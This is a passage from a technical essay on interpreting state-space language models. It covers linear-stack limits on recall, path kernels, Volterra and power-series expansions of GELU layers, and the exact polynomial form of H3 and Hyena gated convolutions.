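Let d be the score of "1" minus the score of "2". After A 1 B 2, changing the last token from A to B must lower d from above zero to below zero. After A 2 B 1, the same change must raise it. In a linear stack, the last token adds a fixed amount to d whatever came before, so changing it from A to B shifts d by the same amount in both cases. The model can therefore get at most three of the four texts right. This holds for any choice of kernels, embedding, width or depth, and biases don't help because they only add constants. The argument uses only superposition, so it also applies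 to linear layers whose weights vary with position.

There is an easier version of the task in which the current token is always the same trigger, written here as an exclamation mark. The model has to recall the token that came after its earlier appearance:

```
! 1 1 2 !  →  1
! 2 1 1 !  →  2
1 1 ! 2 !  →  2
1 2 ! 1 !  →  1
```

Swapping the second and fourth tokens must lower d when the earlier trigger is first and raise d when it is third. Additivity again rules this out, so a linear stack fails with three distinct tokens and a sequence length of five.

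Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested trained models on both kinds of recall in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which introduced H3. On the trigger task, with 30 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of 20, a two-layer S4D model scored 35.6%, against 5% for guessing. On a task with several keys and values, it scored 86.0%, against 25% for guessing. Attention scored 100% on both. The S4D models are not linear stacks, because their nonlinearities let past tokens interact, so the proof does not apply to them. They still scored well below attention, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked ways to compare tokens and to remember what came after a particular event. H3 adds both by multiplying signals.

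Letting the recurrence depend on the current token does not always remove the problem. In *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) studied models whose state is a single number and whose current token sets both the decay and the amount written. They proved that the trigger task has a version, with three tokens and a length of five, that no such model always gets right, assuming the decay factor stays between −1 and 1 and the prediction comes from a threshold on the state. A scalar model whose gate depends on the previous state solves the task for any vocabulary and length, at least in exact arithmetic. The failure is specific to very small models. Zattra and colleagues cite earlier work in which wider input-controlled models with some extra structure solve the task.

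### What exactness is worth

The tables are computed from the weights alone, without running text through the model, and they have no approximation error. Methods for nonlinear networks lack some of these advantages. Chen and colleagues expand ordinary transformers with jets, which are truncated Taylor series treated as functions, and obtain, without using data, tables of which token tends to follow which. Their expansion leaves a remainder that generally does not vanish, however many terms are kept. For a linear network the remainder is zero, so the tables describe the model completely.

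The channels between layers can still be hard to interpret because each may carry several features. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by 100 to one, so many signals must share dimensions. They also observe that rotating the stream doesn't change a transformer's behaviour if the weights are rotated to match, so individual dimensions have no special status. The same is true of a linear stack of S5 layers. S4-style layers, however, apply a separate kernel to each channel, and a rotation would generally mix these kernels. A single channel is therefore a natural unit for timescales, but it need not have a single meaning. Token tables avoid the problem because they start and end at tokens, but they are large.

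The number of paths is a smaller obstacle than it looks. A 24-layer stack has 16.8 million, but an analyst can compute the sum of all paths of a given length without listing them. Let S_r be the sum of the kernels of all paths through exactly r of the layers so far. Adding a layer with kernel M gives

```
new S_r = S_r + M * S_(r−1)
```

which takes at most 300 convolutions for 24 layers. The result plays the same role as the repeated runs in which Elhage and colleagues measured how much longer paths contribute to a transformer, except that it requires no data. It gives the size of each group's kernel, though, and not its effect on the loss.

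Chen and colleagues suggest ranking individual paths by overall importance, measured as the norm of each path's matrix. A path of fixed kernels has one matrix per lag, so the analyst also has to choose how to combine the lags. Adding up the absolute weights gives the largest output that inputs between −1 and 1 can cause. In the two-layer example, the sums are 1 for the direct path, 10 for layer 1, 2 for layer 2 and 20 for the path through both. The square root of the sum of squared weights gives the typical output for random, uncorrelated inputs, and its values for the same paths are 1, 2.29, 1.15 and 4.30. Both measures rank these four paths in the same order, but they can give different rankings. By the first measure, a weight of 3 at lag 0 counts for less than a weight of 0.01 at each of 1,000 lags (3 against 10), but by the second it counts for much more (3 against 0.32). Tokens in real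 text are correlated, so neither number measures the path's actual effect on a given corpus.

If the analyst sums the matrix norms over the lags, a path's norm cannot exceed the product of its layers' norms, so they can discard whole families of paths before computing them. The bound can be very loose. If layer 1 has the kernel 0.9^n and layer 2 has the kernel 1, −0.9, 0, 0 and so on, the product of the norms is 19, but layer 2 exactly undoes layer 1, so the path through both has the kernel 1, 0, 0 and so on, with a norm of 1. Elhage and colleagues measured composition between attention heads in a similar way, dividing the norm of the product of two matrices by the product of their norms and subtracting the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. They later corrected their figure of these scores because of a bug in a linear-algebra library, so computing a few paths in full is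 a sensible check.

Ranking paths by norm also misses cancellation between them. If layer 2 reads what layer 1 wrote and writes back its negative, then F₂F₁ = −F₁, and both paths rank high but sum to zero. This may happen in practice, since Elhage and colleagues found hints that some transformer heads and neurons delete what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. It is therefore worth summing the paths that share a first layer before calling any of them important.

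For a language model, the norm should include the embedding and unembedding, so that a path has norm zero if the unembedding maps its output to zero. This norm can be computed without building the large tables, because the sum of the squared entries of U·G[n]·E equals the trace of G[n]ᵀ·(UᵀU)·G[n]·(EEᵀ), and with 256 channels every matrix in that product is 256 by 256. Subtracting the mean row of U from every row first removes changes that raise all scores equally, which do not affect the predicted probabilities.

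## Putting pointwise nonlinearities back

Path kernels and token tables do not fully describe a trained S4 or S4D model, because each layer passes its filtered signal through a GELU or a GLU. These functions act on each position separately, so all mixing across time still happens in the fixed kernels. An analyst can leave the nonlinearity in place and read the kernels around it, which is exact but gives no formula from input to output. Replacing the nonlinearity with a linear approximation gives a simple formula that holds near one input. Expanding it as a power series gives a formula for all inputs, but that formula can be enormous.

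### Reading the kernels between nonlinearities

We can treat each GELU as a node in a graph and write out only the linear connections between nodes. In a residual stack where each SSM feeds a GELU and then a mixing matrix W, any path that uses a layer crosses that layer's GELU, so two SSM kernels never convolve with each other. For example, the connection from channel j's GELU in layer 1 to channel c's GELU in layer 3 is W₁[c,j]·k₃,c[lag], which is one kernel times one weight. The only kernels to read in the standard S4D model are therefore its 1,536 layer kernels.

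*Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models* (Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) examines S4D kernels on their own, in a model that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. This kind of analysis does establish limits on what the whole model can do. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (Wang and Xue, 2023) proves that if the SSMs are stable and the activations between layers have bounded slope, as GELU does, the memory of the whole stack still fades exponentially.

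We can learn much less from the kernels about which function the model computes. Wang and Xue also prove that two layers can approximate any continuous function applied to each element of a sequence, and their construction sets both recurrence matrices to zero. Every kernel is then zero after lag 0, whether the network computes a square or a sine, and the function depends entirely on the channel weights, the biases and the activation.

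### A straight line through one input

We can linearise a layer by running the model on a reference input, recording the signal y₀[t] that enters the GELU, and replacing the GELU near each y₀[t] with its tangent. The slope of the GELU at x is Φ(x) + x·φ(x), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A small change δ to the input at step s then changes the output at step t by approximately g[t]·k[t−s]·δ, where g[t] is the slope at y₀[t].

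The slope of GELU is 0.5 at x = 0, about 1.08 at x = 1 and about −0.09 at x = −2. The same kernel can therefore apply at full strength at one position and with its sign reversed at another. The layer is still linear for small changes, but it is no longer time-invariant, because each row of its Toeplitz matrix is scaled by its own slope. Path expansion works again, but only for one text and its close neighbours, as with frozen attention patterns.

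A tangent also describes how the output changes, not how much each past input contributes to it. At y₀ = 1, the GELU's slope times its input is 1.08, but its output is 0.84. The difference is the tangent's intercept, which doesn't belong to any particular past input.

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) applies a similar idea to transformers. It fits small linear models to how a disturbance at one layer carries through later layers, around the states that one prompt produces. The fit improves as the transformer gets larger, but the paper presents these models as deliberately local.

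### The GELU as a power series

The GELU is x·Φ(x), and the derivative of Φ is exp(−x²/2)/√(2π). Expanding the exponential, integrating term by term and multiplying by x gives

```
GELU(x) = x/2 + (1/√(2π))·(x² − x⁴/6 + x⁶/40 − x⁸/336 + …)
```

Let a_r be the coefficient of x^r in GELU's Taylor series around 0, so a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ ≈ 0.399. The only odd power in the series is the first. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) trained GELU networks to combine k elements of a cyclic group, which amounts to adding k numbers on a clock face. The networks learned much as the theory for polynomial activations predicts when k was 2, but not when k was 3, which the paper attributes to the missing cubic term. A bias restores this term. For example, adding a constant 0.5 before the GELU gives a cubic coefficient of about −0.11.

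The input to the GELU is the filtered signal, the sum over τ of k[τ]·u[t−τ]. Squaring this sum gives a double sum over pairs of past inputs, cubing it a triple sum, and so on. The layer becomes

```
y[t] = sum over r of  a_r · sum over τ1 … τr of
           k[τ1]···k[τr] · u[t−τ1]···u[t−τr]
```

The weight a_r·k[τ1]···k[τr] is a Volterra kernel. Like an ordinary kernel, it is fixed after training and depends only on lags, but it weights a product of several past inputs. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) describes the Volterra series as a Taylor series with kernels in place of scalar coefficients, and notes that a polynomial activation gives an exact Volterra form of the same degree.

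For the kernel 0.5·0.9^lag, the linear weights are half the kernel, 0.25 at lag 0 and 0.225 at lag 1. The quadratic part gives the product u[t]·u[t−1] a weight of 2·0.399·0.5·0.45 ≈ 0.18, with the factor 2 because the pair occurs in both orders. If both inputs are 1, this product adds almost as much to the output as either input does linearly. The effect of the current input now depends on the previous one, which cannot happen in a linear stack. The interactions a GELU layer can produce are limited, though, because within one channel the weight on a pair of lags is always proportional to k[τ1]·k[τ2].

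Mixing channels relaxes the restriction. Output channel i has the quadratic kernel

```
Q_i[τ1,τ2] = (1/√(2π)) · sum over c of  W[i,c]·k_c[τ1]·k_c[τ2]
```

which is a matrix of rank at most 256 in a layer with 256 channels. Wang and Xue run this construction in the other direction. They approximate an arbitrary Volterra kernel by sums of products of one-lag kernels, and the number of neurons they need does not depend explicitly on the sequence length.

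The factored form is also the only practical way to store the kernels. A polynomial in 1,000 past inputs has about 500,000 coefficients at degree 2 and 42 billion at degree 4. *Volterra Neural Networks (VNNs)* (2019) states that a general filter of degree K and length L requires L^K equations, and *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty of using explicit high-degree filters as layers to this growth.

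At degree 2, one can instead build the quadratic form into the model. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) attaches an explicit quadratic readout to an SSM state and trains it on a system with a known second-order Volterra kernel. The kernel can then be read from the trained coefficients. A small feed-forward network on the same state also learned the task, but more slowly and without exposing the kernel.

### Where the series converges

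The coefficients of the GELU's power series shrink factorially, so the series converges for every x. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which serves as the gate in a GLU, has a series that starts 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 and converges only for |x| below π. Although σ is smooth for all real x, its denominator is zero at the complex numbers iπ and −iπ, where exp(−x) equals −1, and a power series around 0 cannot converge farther out than the nearest such point. At x = 4, the first four partial sums are 1.5, 0.17, 2.3 and −1.15, while the true value is 0.98. *Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective* (2021) notes that convolutional networks with ReLU or sigmoid activations often need an infinite Volterra series.

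Convergence everywhere does not make a short series accurate:

| x | Up to x² | Up to x⁴ | Up to x⁶ | GELU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 5.09 | −0.30 | 6.98 | 3.00 |

At x = 3, the Taylor series of GELU around 0 needs terms up to x²⁴ to come within 1%. The kernel 0.5·0.9^lag sums to 5, so inputs between −1 and 1 can produce outputs close to 5. At x = 5, the x²⁴ term alone is about −12,600, and the other terms have to cancel it to give a result of about 5.

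One remedy is to keep the signal small. In *NN2Poly*, Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021) turn trained feed-forward networks into polynomials by Taylor-expanding each activation around 0. They scale the inputs to between −1 and 1 and train the network so that the absolute weights into each hidden neuron sum to 1, which keeps the neuron's input in the same range. They acknowledge that this constraint can make training slower and less effective. For an SSM, the corresponding condition is that the absolute kernel values sum to at most 1, which a slowly decaying kernel can meet only if those values are small.

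Another option is to choose better coefficients. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the polynomial with the smallest mean squared error for normally distributed inputs. For a single GELU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best quadratic is 0.07 + 0.5x + 0.21x², whose x² coefficient is about half the Taylor value. The quadratic's mean squared error is 1.8% of the output's variance, compared with 28% for the best straight line and 26% for the Taylor series cut at x².

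The Volterra form works for any polynomial, so the a_r can come from a fit instead of a Taylor series. Fitted polynomials can also approximate a sigmoid gate over a range wider than π. But the fitted coefficients depend on an assumption about the signal, so the expansion no longer depends only on the weights. Belrose and Rigg's quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a one-hidden-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They consider degree 2 the practical limit for their method, since the coefficient tensor grows as the input dimension to the power of the degree.

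### Why layer normalisation breaks the expansion

Layer normalisation divides by the current vector's standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. Only constant polynomials have this property. Implementations add a small number ε to the variance before taking the square root, which gives the function a power series around zero, but the series converges only while the variance is below ε. With the common default ε = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation must stay below about 0.003.

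Expanding around a typical variance v₀ instead works for variances between 0 and 2v₀, but the coefficients then depend on v₀. The variance also depends on every channel, so every term couples all the channels. Batch normalisation has neither problem, because at inference it is affine and can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

Normalisation can also be removed from transformers after training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025) removed all layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model, and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. This suggests that layer normalisation might also be removable from a trained S4 model, though their evidence is only about GPT-2.

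### The forward pass of an S4D classifier

The most ambitious use of the power series on an SSM so far is by Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks*. They begin with a network of coupled oscillators on a ring, where each node has a complex state ψ. The equations for ψ are nonlinear, but substituting x = exp(iψ) gives the linear equation x′(t) = K·x(t). If the coupling between two nodes depends only on their separation around the ring, the eigenvectors of K are the discrete Fourier modes, which are waves that travel around the ring.

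S4D-Lin is the version of S4D with modes a_n = −1/2 + iπn. If D is the diagonal matrix of these modes and F is the Fourier matrix, with inverse F†, then K = F·D·F† is a ring network with the same modes, and each mode of the SSM corresponds to one wave. Shikder and colleagues trained S4D on synthetic 900-step series that contained either noise alone or noise plus a 15 Hz or 20 Hz sine wave. The energy of a single mode, its squared size summed over time, separated the three classes.

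The ring is a way of drawing the state and is not part of the trained model. The step from D to K works for any diagonal matrix, and any other unitary matrix could replace F, since this change of basis leaves every output the same. Listing the modes in a different order would produce different waves. The rest of the derivation depends only on the modes.

Their expression for the whole classifier, with the recurrence already unrolled, is

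```
O = (1/T) · W · sum over t of  GELU( Re(C·x[t]) )
```

where O holds one score per class and T is the number of steps. They replace the GELU with its power series and write the real part of z as (z + z̄)/2. The term of degree r then becomes a sum of products of r mode amplitudes or their conjugates. These are the Volterra kernels in another form, because each amplitude is itself a sum over past inputs. The mode form is more compact for long sequences. With 64 modes there are 8,256 distinct quadratic products of amplitudes and conjugates, whatever the sequence length.

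Shikder and colleagues then tested the expression on SelfRegulationSCP1, a dataset of recordings of neural signals with two classes. Their model had one layer, 64 modes, 64 channels and a fixed step size of 0.01. They kept the eigenvalues fixed and trained the readout W and the mode-mixing matrix C. They measured how much of the output margin, the difference between the two class scores, each truncation explained:

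| Terms kept | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Linear | 83% |
| Linear and quadratic | 94% |
| Full GELU | 100% |

They also picked out individual interactions. For example, the time-averaged product of modes 4 and 8 has different distributions in the two classes.

Shikder and colleagues got the 94% with a fitted quadratic, not the Taylor coefficients, so the exact result for the infinite series does not apply to it. They rescaled the activations, clipped them to between −1 and 1, and fitted Chebyshev polynomials (a numerically stable basis for ordinary polynomials) by weighted least squares. This was sensible because the Taylor series behaves badly when cut at x². But clipping is itself a nonlinearity that no Volterra kernel represents, and the rescaling makes the coefficients depend on the range of the activations.

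They call their expansion a Carleman embedding, after a technique that turns a nonlinear system into an infinite linear one by tracking powers of its variables. They contrast it with Taylor expansion, which they describe as accurate only in a restricted neighbourhood. For the GELU, however, the two expansions are the same, since a function has only one power series around a given point. They justify the expansion by the activation being analytic, but this argument doesn't carry over to GLU models, because the sigmoid is analytic at every real number and its series around zero still diverges for inputs beyond ±π.

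The main text calls these figures shares of classification accuracy, which is a different quantity from the margin. Shikder and colleagues also excluded the test samples that the model misclassified, so the figures don't show how well the quadratic model tracks the network on those samples. The 100% figure comes from comparing the network with itself.

The linear share is also weaker evidence of long-range computation than it seems. Because the model averages over time, an input at step s enters the linear term with the weight (1/T)·(k[0] + … + k[T−1−s]). The modes have a time constant of 200 steps, so this weight is nearly constant for inputs that arrive at least several hundred steps before the end. If the encoder in front of the SSM is linear, 83% of the margin therefore comes from little more than a weighted sum of the raw readings. The quadratic term, averaged over time, measures the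 power of the filtered signals. Apart from effects at the ends, it depends on the strength of each frequency and how the sensors' signals align with each other, but not on when anything happened.

### More than one layer

Shikder and colleagues claim that their results generalise across modern SSM architectures, which is mostly right for the linear recurrence. But their claim to explain a model end to end is based on one real dataset and a model with one GELU. The S4D models on the Long Range Arena have six layers and, in most cases, a GLU in each. There does not seem to be a published reply to the paper yet.

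In a deep stack, the output of the first GELU feeds into the second, so the degrees of their polynomial approximations multiply. Quadratic approximations in six layers give a polynomial of degree up to 64, and with 1,000 past inputs a general polynomial of that degree has more than 10¹⁰³ coefficients. Morala and colleagues give the example of cubic expansions in four hidden layers, which produce degree 81, and call this excessive for data with quadratic relations. They cap the total degree at 2 or 3 and report that the higher coefficients tend to be close to zero in practice. However, their examples are simulations and tabular data with few variables. They leave images for future work because each pixel would be a variable, and long sequences have the same problem because each lag would be one.

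Nonlinearities also mix the paths. If signals a and b reach a quadratic node together, the output contains a² + 2ab + b², where 2ab depends on both paths. In the simplest version of their jet expansion, Chen and colleagues replace f(a + b) with a weighted sum of f(a) and f(b), which keeps the paths separate and leaves the interaction in the remainder. They found that the expansion could still come close to a transformer's output scores, with a cosine similarity near 1. But comparing two tokens requires a term like 2ab, so for recall tasks the remainder may contain the interesting part.

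Another approach is to train networks that are polynomials from the start. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies a GLU without its sigmoid, (W₁x) ∘ (W₂x), which is quadratic in x. For any chosen output direction, the layer reduces to a symmetric matrix whose eigenvectors show which input patterns matter. This reduction is exact and requires no data.

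Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked such layers and analysed them without multiplying out the polynomial. Their algorithm works on the factored weights, and the compute it needs grows linearly with depth and with the fourth power of the width. On photographs of house numbers, a three-layer model of degree up to 8 reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network and 23% for a linear model. They could discard about 70% of the three-layer model's internal dimensions without losing accuracy. Interactions with the constant input, which are linear operations, made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers, so most of the quadratic computation was in the last layer.

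Dooms and colleagues also used a normalisation that folds into the weights after training, which avoids the problem with layer normalisation. The loss in performance seems moderate in larger models, since they cite Pearce and colleagues' finding that transformers with bilinear layers are 6% less sample-efficient. These networks have no recurrence, so they demonstrate the factored approach only for the nonlinear half of an SSM block.

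## Expanding gated long convolutions: H3 and Hyena

A bilinear layer needs no approximation because the product of two linear maps is already a polynomial. H3 and Hyena apply the same idea across time by multiplying signals that have passed through long convolutions. One term can therefore combine inputs thousands of steps apart, with a weight that comes directly from the trained filters.

### The recurrence and its matrix form

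Poli and colleagues build a Hyena operator of order N from N+1 projections of the input, called v, x₁, …, x_N here, and N filters h₁, …, h_N:

```
z₁[t]      = v[t]
z_(n+1)[t] = x_n[t] · (h_n * z_n)[t]      for n = 1 … N
y[t]       = z_(N+1)[t]
```

The gates x_n can take any real value, unlike the sigmoid gates of a GLU.

Over a whole sequence, filtering is multiplication by the Toeplitz matrix S_n of the filter h_n. Gating is multiplication by a diagonal matrix D_n that has x_n[0], x_n[1] and so on along its diagonal. The operator is therefore

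```
y = D_N·S_N ··· D₂·S₂·D₁·S₁·v
```

where the input determines every D and training fixes every S. Diagonal and Toeplitz matrices generally do not commute. If they did, all the gates could move to the left, and an operator of any order would reduce to one convolution followed by one gate.

Gated State Spaces (2022) is the case N = 1, with y = x₁·(h₁ * v). H3 is the case N = 2. Fu and colleagues write it as Q·SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K)·V), so H3's key K takes the place of Hyena's v. The filter h₂ is an S4D kernel, and h₁ comes from an SSM whose matrix A shifts every entry of the state down by one place. That state holds the most recent inputs, so h₁ is a short list of freely learned weights.

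A Hyena operator's order can mislead anyone extracting its filters, because the definition of order N has N long filters, but Poli and colleagues count only N−1 long convolutions when calculating their models' compute. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) writes order 2 as y = q·(h * (k·v)), with one long filter h between two gates, where q, k and v have each passed through a short filter. This is the definition with h₁ equal to 1 at lag 0 and 0 elsewhere.

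### The operator as a polynomial

For order 2, substituting each line of the recurrence into the next gives

```
y[t] = sum over r ≤ s ≤ t of
           h₂[t−s]·h₁[s−r] · x₂[t]·x₁[s]·v[r]
```

Suppose there is one channel and the projections multiply the input by constants w₂, w₁ and w_v. The product u[t]·u[s]·u[r] then has the weight w₂·w₁·w_v·h₂[t−s]·h₁[s−r]. These weights form a Volterra kernel of degree 3 that is fixed after training and depends only on lags. An operator of order N has N filters and N+1 input factors, so it is a polynomial of degree N+1. The expansion is exact for inputs of any size because the operator contains only sums and products.

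With many channels, the constants come from the projection matrices X₂, X₁ and V. In channel i, the coefficient of u_a[t]·u_b[s]·u_c[r] is X₂[i,a]·X₁[i,b]·V[i,c] times the channel's two filter values. Short convolutions spread each factor over a few neighbouring positions but do not change the degree.

At position 1,023, the output of an order-2 operator with one channel is a polynomial that sums 524,800 products, and all of their weights come from two lists of 1,024 filter values.

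A GELU layer puts weight on products of any two past inputs. In a Hyena operator without short convolutions, every product includes the current input, because the last gate multiplies everything else. If that gate is zero at some position, the output there is zero regardless of the earlier inputs.

The degree also gives a simple check, because doubling the input of an order-N operator should multiply its output by 2^(N+1). For example, with order 1, the filter 0.5·0.9^lag and projections that pass the input through unchanged, the inputs 1, 1 give 1·(0.5 + 0.45) = 0.95 at the second position. The inputs 2, 2 give 3.8, four times as much. If the output scales differently, the analyst has probably included a residual connection, a bias or a normalisation step.

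Gating breaks superposition but leaves the operator time-invariant, although biases complicate the shift test. If the projections are u + b and the order is 1, an all-zero input produces b²·(h[0] + … + h[t]), which changes with t. Prepending zeros to the input therefore does more than delay the output, even though the weights still depend only on lags.

If the filter is a single decaying exponential, the gate-filter-gate form y = q·(h * (k·v)) is also a recurrence:

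```
x[t] = λ·x[t−1] + k[t]·v[t]
y[t] = q[t]·x[t]
```

The input affects what enters the state and what leaves it, but the decay λ is constant. *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing*, a blog post on Hyena by Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, calls such a system "weakly time varying". *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes H3 and Hyena as weakly time-*invariant*, in contrast to Mamba. Both labels describe a fixed λ with an input-dependent B or C, though they sound opposed.

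### Fixed kernels and the matrix for one text

There are two ways to read the operator. An analyst can read the filters and projections, which are the same for every text. Or they can run the model on one text, record the gates, and multiply out the matrices to get H(u), which satisfies y = H(u)·v. For order 2, its entries are

```
H(u)[t,r] = x₂[t] · sum over s of  h₂[t−s]·x₁[s]·h₁[s−r]
```

Poli and colleagues plotted such matrices for trained models on sentences like "Attention is all you need. Attention is", next to attention patterns from a transformer. The entries can be negative, since no softmax normalises them, and their magnitudes are around 0.001. The plots show absolute values, so positive and negative entries look the same. Each channel has its own matrix, so the 355-million-parameter model, which has 36 layers of 1,024 channels, produces 36,864 matrices for every text.

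Like a frozen attention pattern, H(u) holds only for the text that produced it. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of which signal to freeze. In y = q·(h * (k·v)), k and v play identical roles, so we can freeze k and treat v as the signal being moved, or the reverse. Both choices give the same output but different matrices, and the induction example below shows how much the matrices can differ.

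### Induction by hand

An order-2 operator can do the induction task that defeats every linear stack. Give it one channel for each ordered pair of tokens (a,b), and set

- q[t] = 1 if token t is a, otherwise 0
- k[s] = 1 if token s−1 is a, otherwise 0
- v[s] = 1 if token s is b, otherwise 0
- h[lag] = 1 at every lag

All three projections are linear in the token embeddings. The signal k needs a short filter that delays its input by one step, which the shift SSM provides in H3 and the short convolutions provide in Hyena. *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* also credits these short filters with making induction possible.

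On the sequence A B B A, the channel (A,B) computes:

| Position | Token | q | k | v | k·v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The product k·v marks position 1, where B follows A. The flat filter carries that mark forward, and q passes it to the output when A returns. At position 3, the channel (A,A) is 0 because A has not followed A, and the channels for pairs that start with B are 0 because the current token is not B. If the unembedding adds each channel (a,b) to the score of b, the model predicts B. The same weights predict correctly on all eight short texts in the linear-stack proofs.

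The two versions of H(u) differ here. If we freeze q and k, the last row of the matrix for channel (A,B) is 0 1 0 0, so the output at position 3 draws on position 1 alone. If we freeze q and v, the row is 0 1 1 0, and position 2 seems to matter as much as position 1.

Reading the filter alone would not reveal induction either. In a linear layer, a filter of all ones would only add up the inputs. The induction algorithm is in the projections and the order of the gates. A trained H3 cannot have an exactly flat filter, because S4D modes always decay. With a time constant of 1,000 steps, a pair seen 1,000 steps ago would have a weight of 0.37.

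If A has been followed twice by B and once by C, the channels (A,B) and (A,C) hold 2 and 1. The operator therefore counts how often each token has followed the current one in the text. Akyürek and colleagues trained models to infer random regular languages (languages that a finite automaton can generate) from example strings, and found that the transformers' predictions closely matched smoothed counts of this kind, often over longer contexts. Matching the last two tokens instead of one takes five factors in each term: two for the current context, two for the earlier one and one for the token to copy. This requires a Hyena operator of order 4, or more than one layer.

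A single order-1 operator cannot do the task if its projections act on each position separately. Its output is x₁[t] times a weighted sum over past tokens. When the current token is always the same trigger, x₁[t] is a constant and the score is additive in the past tokens, so the earlier proof for linear stacks applies however many channels the operator has. Two such layers can do the task, because the first can mark where b follows a and the second can add up the marks.

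### The cost in channels

Using one channel for each ordered pair of tokens requires s² channels for a vocabulary of s tokens. That is 16 channels for DNA, which has four tokens, and 2.5 billion for a language model with 50,000 tokens.

Fu and colleagues construct a smaller solution for key-value recall, in which the model sees pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 and must return the value of a key that appears again at the end. Each key has its own head, which writes the value in binary, so four keys and four values take 4 heads of 2 channels. In general, the width is the number of keys times the number of bits per value, or about 800,000 channels for 50,000 keys and 50,000 values.

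The binary code works only if each key has the same value throughout the sequence. If a key appears once with the value 01 and once with the value 10, the sum is 11, which is the code for a third value. This would often happen in natural text, where most words have several successors. Using one channel per key-value pair avoids the problem by counting the two values separately.

MultiHyena, the multi-head version of Hyena by Massaroli and colleagues, stores much more. It splits the channels into heads of width w. Each head forms all w² products k_i[s]·v_j[s], passes them through one shared filter, and multiplies the resulting w-by-w matrix by the vector q[t]. With a flat filter, the output is the sum over s of (q[t]·k[s])·v[s], which is attention without the softmax. A head therefore stores about w² numbers with only w channels.

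Massaroli and colleagues prove that a MultiHyena layer with O(log s) heads and a model size of O(√s·log s) can solve associative recall, or key-value lookup, for a vocabulary of size s. Ignoring constant factors, √s·log₂ s is about 3,500 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The heads did help in practice. On the Pile, a large text dataset, a small MultiHyena model reached a perplexity of 8.7 after 300 billion tokens, against 9.3 for both Hyena and a transformer.

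### Recall in trained models

The S4D models that fell well short of attention on the trigger task and on key-value recall had no gates. Fu and colleagues gave the same tests to two gated models, also with two layers. Next to the earlier scores, their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Guessing | S4D, no gates | Gated State Spaces, order 1 | H3, order 2 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
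| Trigger | 5.0 | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Key-value recall | 25.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The order-1 model did worse than the ungated one on both tasks, so a gate alone did not help. This fits the argument about order 1, but the argument does not fully explain it, because it covers a single operator and these models had two layers and feed-forward networks (MLPs). Training or the small width of 32 channels may also have contributed.

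H3 also outperformed S4D on real text. On OpenWebText, S4D had a perplexity of 24.9, Gated State Spaces 24.0, H3 21.0 and a transformer 20.6.

H3's perfect score depended on the small vocabulary and short sequences. Poli and colleagues ran key-value recall at a length of 2,048. As the vocabulary grew from 10 to 40 tokens, H3's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, Hyena's from 100% to 85%, and a transformer's from 100% to 82%. H3 and Hyena are polynomials of the same degree here, so the difference must come from the filters and how well they train.

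In a further experiment, Poli and colleagues kept the order-2 gates and changed only how the model represents its filters, with a sequence length of 131,072 and a vocabulary of 30. Hyena's own filters reached 97.2%. Filters from a similar small network without Hyena's decay window and short convolutions reached 14.3%, and the four other kinds, including S4 kernels, scored below 1%. The way a model represents its filters therefore strongly affects what it learns, even when the form of the polynomial, which sets what the operator could compute, stays the same.

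These long sequences are easier than their length suggests because the keys repeat. A sequence of 131,072 tokens contains 65,536 pairs, so with 30 possible tokens each key appears more than 2,000 times on average, and a model can answer from a recent copy without finding one distant item. The transformer in the same series scored only 32.4% at a length of about 30,000. Poli and colleagues attribute its low score to the training set of 2,000 examples and say that transformers can solve the task with enough data.

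They also report that a single Hyena layer with 64 channels fully solved recall with a vocabulary of 40. Using one channel per pair would take up to 1,600 channels, so the trained layer must use a more compact method. Poli and colleagues left identifying that method to future research. The layer would be a good test case for the methods in this section because its filters and projections determine its exact polynomial.

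### Gated convolutions as arithmetic circuits

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, asked what gated convolutions can compute in general. They defined a minimal layer called BaseConv,

```
y = (u·W + b₁) ∘ (h * u + b₂)
```

where ∘ multiplies elementwise. Each layer is a polynomial of degree 2. The biases b₁ and b₂ have a separate value for every position, so unlike Hyena's filters, they make the layer depend on absolute position.

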